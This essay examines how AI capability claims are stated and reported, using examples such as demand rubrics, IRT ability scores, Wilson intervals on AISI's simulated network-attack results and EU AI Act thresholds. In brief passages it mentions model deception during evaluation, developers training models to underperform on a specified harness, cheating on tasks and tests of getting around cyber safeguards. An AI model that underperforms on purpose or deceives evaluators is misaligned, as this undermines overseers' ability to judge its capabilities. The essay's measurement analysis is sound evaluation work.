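Other researchers have tried to discover the dimensions from test results. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. One study of language models found three abilities, another found one, and Epoch AI, using a similar method, found two. The ADeLe Team attributes these differences to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the tested systems differ in it, so if every model can spell, spelling won't appear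 among the factors, however much people rely on it.

Each ADeLe dimension has a rubric, based on the judgement of several experts, that describes the levels of demand. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each problem. A chemistry question might get a high level for scientific knowledge and a low one for understanding other people. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) follows the same method with its own set of 18 capabilities. Its rubrics give a description and examples for each level, from 0, where a problem doesn't require the capability, to 5, where it requires a very high level of it.

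A language model rates the problems that will then be used to test language models. Prunty and colleagues argue that this isn't circular because the rater only applies a rubric, the rubrics encode human judgement, and earlier work found good agreement between such ratings and those of human experts. This seems a fair answer, since the ratings don't depend on who solved which problems. The ratings could still be wrong if the rubric omits a feature that makes problems harder for language models but not for people, such as an odd layout.

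After a system attempts the problems, the evaluator plots its success rate against the demand level for each dimension and fits a curve. A natural measure of ability is the level at which success falls to 50%, which corresponds to the point in item response theory where ability (θ) equals item difficulty (b). If a hypothetical model solves 95% of problems at level 1 for reasoning, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its reasoning ability is 3.

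Prunty and colleagues compare an ability score to the height a high jumper can clear. Her next jump is much easier to predict from knowing that she can clear two metres than from knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on where the bar was. But each problem in ADeLe has 18 demands. A model may fail a problem at level 3 for reasoning because the problem also requires specialist knowledge, so the curve for reasoning is misleading unless the evaluator controls for the other demands.

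The ADeLe Team tested how well demand levels predict success for 15 models, including GPT-4o and o1. It measured the accuracy of the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the method rates success as more likely for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

| | New problems from familiar tasks | Problems from unseen tasks |
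| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The method loses little accuracy on unseen tasks, which is good evidence that demand levels capture something that carries over between tasks. It still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. AUROC also measures only the ordering, so a method could score well while greatly overestimating the chance of success on every problem. The 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version.

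### Whether demands replace the task

Suppose K's reasoning ability is 3 on such a scale. This means that K solves about half of the problems at level 3 for reasoning, provided it can meet their other demands. The score therefore describes a task without naming a benchmark or a single problem, just as "can clear two metres" describes the task of jumping over a bar at that height. In S(m, t, e), t is now a description of problems by their demands instead of a list. The description also covers problems that nobody has written yet, which is a considerable improvement on a benchmark score.

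Someone who holds that capabilities are dispositions could reply that the claim is about a property of K, which the problems only help us to identify. We can measure temperature by the expansion of mercury, but "the bath is at 40°C" isn't a claim about mercury. The comparison is fair, but temperature also predicts when things melt, how gases expand and which way heat will flow, and thermodynamics explains why a single quantity predicts all of these. If levels of reasoning predicted as much, "level 3" might come to name a property of K that people could understand without thinking of problems. The results on unseen tasks are a modest step in that direction. At present, though, someone who doubts that K is at level 3 can do little except give it more problems at about that level.

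More general descriptions can already settle some disputes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that studies disagreed about whether AI can reason, partly because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. The same model could pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones, so the claim that it can reason was too vague to debate without specifying a level.

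A demand scale may still have a comparison class built in. When setting levels, Prunty and colleagues were guided by the proportion of people who would have the capability at each one. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could at level 5. A profile also depends on elicitation, because giving K a calculator would flatten its curve for arithmetic without making any sum less demanding.

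### Same answers, different abilities

An ability score also depends on what the analyst assumes an ability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, analysed the same test results under four theories. They gave seven open language models eight tasks, including recommending films, recognising sarcasm and deciding which of two words comes first in the alphabet. Each question came in several wordings.

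| Theory | What an ability is | What the analyst has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical test theory | An average score | Every question counts equally |
| Item response theory | A position on a scale shared with the questions | The difficulty and slope of each question |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Mastery of several separate skills | Which skills each question requires |
| Bayesian network | Mastery of skills that depend on one another | Which skills each question requires, and which skills support others |

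The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But although one of the Qwen models had the same average score on the sarcasm task as on a task about word categories, item response theory gave it a lower ability on the sarcasm task because the sarcasm questions were easier.

The estimates of social reasoning differed more. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor film recommendations could only lower the estimate of a model's social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included a skill called world knowledge, which film recommendations required. Since the models did comparatively well on sarcasm, the network attributed the poor recommendations more to weak world knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

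Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is correct. It would be hasty to conclude that a capability claim needs a theory as a fourth item. If social reasoning is a real skill that the models have to some degree, the two estimates conflict and at least one is wrong. An evaluator could investigate by putting all the relevant facts about the films in the prompt, so that world knowledge mattered less. If "social reasoning" only names a quantity in a statistical model, the estimates don't conflict, but neither makes sense until the analyst says which statistical model it comes from.

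All four analyses also make an assumption about elicitation by treating ability as what remains when the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of asking a question. Jo and Wilson kept the sampling settings fixed and didn't let the models reason at length or take the best of several attempts. Their estimates therefore average over wording and hold the rest of the elicitation constant.

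### Whether capability has a y-axis

A graph of AI progress needs a measure of capability on its vertical axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, argues that no existing measure is suitable. To tell whether progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger improvement than another, we need a measure whose equal steps stand for equal amounts of capability, not one that only ranks models correctly.

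The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the axis. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons roughly fitted

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with C on their original scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. A graph of C therefore rises in a straight line, while the horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 each year. If the horizon itself measured capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The essay's author finds this implausible, and suggests that the exponential growth may reflect how human working time increases with difficulty.

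Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on it, but which jumps are equal depends on the formula. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the data about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the curve). A different curve would change the sizes of the gaps between models. Changes in the benchmarks could also distort the trend. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which might explain some of the apparent acceleration that year, though the essay calls this evidence far from conclusive.

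Even if every benchmark had the same slope and fitted the Rasch model perfectly, each step up the scale would only multiply a model's odds of answering a test question correctly by a fixed factor. Doubling those odds doesn't necessarily make the model twice as good at mathematics, or even add the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

The large differences between models would probably remain under a different curve. The essay concedes that changing the curve would mainly affect the gaps between closely ranked models. If the errors in different parts of the scale are roughly independent, they will also partly cancel over a large gap, so the claim that Astra is far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fairly safe. Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for other models is less safe, because it depends on the size of the steps as well as their order.

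Early thermometers had a similar problem because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but better theory and instruments eventually solved it. The essay considers a similar solution less likely for AI, because the rival measures follow differently shaped growth curves and there are few fixed points, like freezing and boiling, to calibrate them.

Many decisions don't require such a scale. The objection applies to treating a score as an amount of general capability, not to a success rate on a task that someone wants done. If K's errors on two-digit sums fall from 2% to 1%, the office manager has half as many mistakes to correct, whether or not K has become twice as capable. The essay recommends the same approach to bigger questions. Someone who asks whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and tests of specific attacks, each with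 its own units.

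## Writing a full claim and reading a short one

The office manager needs no further detail when told that K's errors have fallen from 2% to 1%, because she knows which sums her staff send, which prompt they use and which version of K they bought. A full claim gives a stranger, who knows none of this, the details needed to check whether it is true.

### The form

Most results fit this pattern:

> This version of system m, including these parts, succeeded at task t in k of n attempts under this scoring rule, using elicitation method e and a budget of at most B. Its success rate under those conditions is probably between a and b.

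A claim that uses a comparative term, such as "expert-level" or "superhuman", must also name the comparison group and the conditions its members worked under. If the claim extends beyond the conditions tested, it must give the range of conditions it covers and say whether it holds for some or all of them, as in "K gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right with some prompt that doesn't contain the answers".

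Two published checklists cover much of the same information. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four entries: what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which factors the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability. Carro and colleagues list seven elements for describing any capability evaluation.

| Item in a full claim | Evaluation Card | Carro and colleagues' framework |
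| --- | --- | --- |
| System and boundary | No entry | Architecture, name and version |
| Task and scoring | Skills the questions require | Task, test data, criteria and who applies them |
| Elicitation and budget | Factors averaged over or held fixed | Prompting, access, settings, tools and budget |
| Success rate and uncertainty | What a higher score means | Metric and statistical analysis |
| Comparison class | No entry | Baselines |
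| "Some" or "every" | Partly, under factors averaged over | No entry |

The card has no entry for the system, which matters when one product name covers two versions of a model. The card's question about theory matters more for ability scores, such as Astra's 167, than for a success rate, where a higher score just means more successes.

Carro and colleagues treat tools, settings and budget as part of the "evaluated subject", whereas the form above counts them as elicitation. Either classification works if the claim lists both what is being evaluated and how it was elicited. Carro and colleagues say evaluators typically use baselines when the goal is to compare, so their framework, like the form above, doesn't require a comparison class for a plain success rate.

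### One result, short and long

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The exercise has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. A short headline might be "Claude Mythos can take over a company network". The full claim is longer:

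> AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. The checkpoint's success rate under these conditions is probably between 11% and 60%.

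A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, which the developer may go on training. The full claim mentions two checkpoints because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer one had finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces a public disagreement partly to both checkpoints being called Mythos Preview. Some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, which was true of the early version, while others had the later, much stronger version in mind.

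The headline's phrase "a company network" is also ambiguous. The result is about one network, but many readers will take the phrase to mean a typical one. AISI concludes more narrowly that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already gained access, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A full claim can cite a published description of the setup instead of repeating it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup for AISI's tests of the newer checkpoint. The agent uses compaction, as ARC Prize's adapter does, and in the cyber exercises it learns only whether it has completed the task. AISI probably used much the same setup in April.

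The token budget may have affected the earlier checkpoint's result more than the newer one's. The earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the newer checkpoint's average progress levelled off before the limit, at fewer than the full 32 steps.

Neither the headline nor the full claim needs a comparison class. AISI's 20-hour estimate indicates the size of the task, but it isn't a human success rate, so it can't show that Mythos Preview was better than professionals at the exercise.

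### What ten attempts can show

The intervals here are Wilson intervals, a standard method for small samples. If the true success rate is p, the share of successes in n independent attempts will usually be within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 95% interval contains every p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31–83% for 6 in 10. The first checkpoint therefore probably falls short of an 80% standard, while the newer one might meet it. Either checkpoint's true rate could be above or below 50%.

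These results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, let alone twice as good. The two intervals overlap, but that can happen even when there is a real difference, so it is safer to estimate the difference directly. One standard method combines the two Wilson intervals and puts the newer checkpoint's advantage between −12 and +60 percentage points. If the checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

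AISI's second exercise, Cooling Tower, also provides evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had not completed it. "The newer checkpoint did better in AISI's tests" is a fair summary of both exercises.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This matches the first checkpoint's result but doesn't show that the two are equally good, since by the same method the true difference could be as much as 36 points in either direction.

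"The first model to finish" is true of the models AISI had tested, but "the first model able to finish" is a stronger claim. The models didn't all get the same number of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 and three others had only five each at the full budget. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the older models' failures, because even Claude Opus 4.6, the next best in April, averaged only 16 steps against Mythos Preview's 22.

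All these calculations concern how much results vary by chance between attempts at one exercise. Even a thousand attempts at The Last Ones wouldn't show how a model does on other networks.

### Two published headlines

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* covers the May result. "All" means both of AISI's exercises, and "clear" means at least once in ten attempts. The headline is accurate in that sense, but a reader might think the model can reliably finish both. If its true success rates were 60% and 30%, it would finish both only 18% of the time with one attempt at each.

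Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* covers a later result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two models solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which gives a Wilson interval of 76–100%. The five hours in Engadget's headline is the time of the fastest run, and the article explains that the median run took about 15 hours.

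The headline omits two conditions that matter more. First, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it didn't test the system that customers use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* separately reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards. Second, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. "Cracks" suggests breaking in from outside, which this exercise didn't test.

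### "High-impact capabilities"

Laws also contain capability claims. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

This definition gives a comparison class, the most advanced models, but no date. GPT-5 was among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Thirteen months later, Astra was 17 points ahead of it on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 could therefore have left the class, though the model itself was unchanged, if "most advanced" is judged at the time of assessment, but it stays in the class permanently if the term is judged at release.

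If a law covers models based on how they compare with others, it may sometimes be reasonable for an older model to drop out of its scope. Once stronger models are available to everyone, the older one may add little to the danger. But it can still do whatever harm it could do before, and it may be easier to misuse than its successors if they have better safeguards or if anyone can download the older model. A law meant to prevent that harm needs a fixed standard as well as a relative one.

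The Act also has a fixed standard, but it is based on training compute. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Checking this doesn't require a task, a prompt or a comparison with rival models, but the number is only a stand-in for capability. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU's Code of Practice said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but feared it would soon stop working as intended. The Commission can change the threshold.

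The definition also leaves open which capabilities have to match. Suppose three models each lead on a different kind of task. None qualifies if a model has to match the others on every task, but a narrow specialist might qualify if one task is enough. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) avoid this problem by combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into one number or a few. Their report, part of the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. With one number, regulators can rank the models, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide how close to the top counts as a match.

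The Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for the evaluation but doesn't specify an elicitation method. The Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Such methods include adapting the computing budget, tools, further training and prompts.

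Requiring elicitation methods to match what misusers could do sets the range of methods that "some elicitation" covers. Expected use sets a different range, so one evaluation may have to support two claims. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues say that results at high computing budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do. "State of the art" also adds a comparison class for the evaluators' methods. An evaluation that was state of the art in 2025 might not be in 2026, even if the evaluators repeated it exactly.

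### Company thresholds

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, at which they promise stronger precautions, and the wording changes between versions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One was being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, with tools but no human intervention. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

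| Place | EU definition | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Open | Filled, with "all" severity levels and "many" systems | Filled |
| Elicitation method | Open | Partly filled: tools, no human intervention | Partly filled: users with basic training |
| Success rate | Set by the comparison class | Open | Open, apart from "significantly" |
| Comparison class | Filled, but without a date | None needed | Implied: the same users without the model |

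OpenAI's "all" and "many" make the threshold harder to reach than "some" would. A model that could find only minor flaws or break into only one system wouldn't meet it. But the wording gives no success rate, so it doesn't settle whether one success in fifty attempts at each system is enough. That should probably be enough for harm on this scale, if an attacker can keep trying.

Anthropic's threshold is a claim about uplift for a named group of users. Even if the novice trial's estimate, that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, were exact and covered the whole process, two careful readers could disagree about whether that was "significant" help. A company could settle this beforehand by stating what ratio or difference in success rates would count as significant.

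A framework sometimes has good reason to leave part of a threshold open. A threshold that specified a particular harness would soon go out of date, and a developer could train its model to do badly with that harness. But somebody has to specify the open part before the results come in. A company that decides what "significantly" means after seeing the score can choose whichever reading lets it release the model.

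### When a short claim will do

A short claim is enough when speaker and audience both know what it leaves out. Two engineers who use the same harness every day can say "the new one solves it" and understand each other. The sentence becomes misleading when a press officer repeats it to people who have never seen the harness. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are just practical tools for developers, who need simple numbers to work quickly. They accept this use as legitimate but think developers should still spell out their assumptions, because people often reuse scores outside their original context.

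A short claim is also safe if it stays true under any reasonable way of filling in what it leaves out. For example, "GPT-5.6 Sol can program" holds under each of METR's three ways of counting cheating.

McFadyen and colleagues' results show how to check whether a claim can leave out a particular item, in this case the token budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, evaluators typically allow about 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million increased the average score by only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, although the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Someone reporting a HealthBench score from this setup can therefore leave out the budget if it was at least 16,000 tokens, but someone reporting a FrontierMath score needs to include it.

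The same HealthBench report would still have to give the number of submissions, even if it could safely omit another item. McFadyen and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the model's best submission scored above a cut-off, and letting models resubmit raised the success rate by about 14 points. Models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, so a user who saw only the last answer would get a good one less often than the success rate indicates.

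Budgets are relatively easy to check. These researchers counted a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget, so their curves never fall. If a claim holds at the smallest reasonable budget, it holds at all the larger ones. Prompts and harnesses can't be ordered this way, so evaluators have to try a varied sample and accept that an untested one might give a different result.

### The objection from length

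The obvious objection is that nobody will read full claims. A statute can't list token budgets, a minister answering a question in parliament has perhaps thirty seconds, and a headline has room for about ten words. A developer could also use long qualifications to hide a worrying result, or defend a misleading report by pointing to a clause few readers noticed.

Full claims can be shorter than this suggests. In one 42-word sentence, for example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given AISI's setup and 2.5 million tokens per task, if the tasks resemble those in its test suite. The sentence covers everything in the form except the margin of error, though it refers to the setup without describing it.

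Laws already keep sentences short by defining terms elsewhere. The AI Act uses the phrase "high-impact capabilities" in its operative rules and defines it in another article. The Commission can add benchmarks later without asking parliament to rewrite the law. A statute can therefore leave the elicitation method out of the sentence, as long as it requires some body to specify and publish one.

"Some" and "every" can also shorten a claim. A regulator worried about misuse can ask whether any method within a certain budget gets the model to do the harmful task, without listing prompts and harnesses. This question is short but takes a lot of work to investigate. Since it covers every method within the budget, a developer can't dismiss a positive result by pointing out that the evaluators used an unusual prompt.

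Claims made in public debate usually have to leave out some conditions. A writer can keep the ones most likely to change what readers conclude and link to the rest. For the April result, a reasonable sentence would be "Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in 3 of 10 tries, starting with access to it." It leaves out the checkpoint, the token budget and the margin of error, all of which a security manager would want. But a casual news reader would still learn that the network was simulated and undefended, and that the model failed more often than it succeeded.
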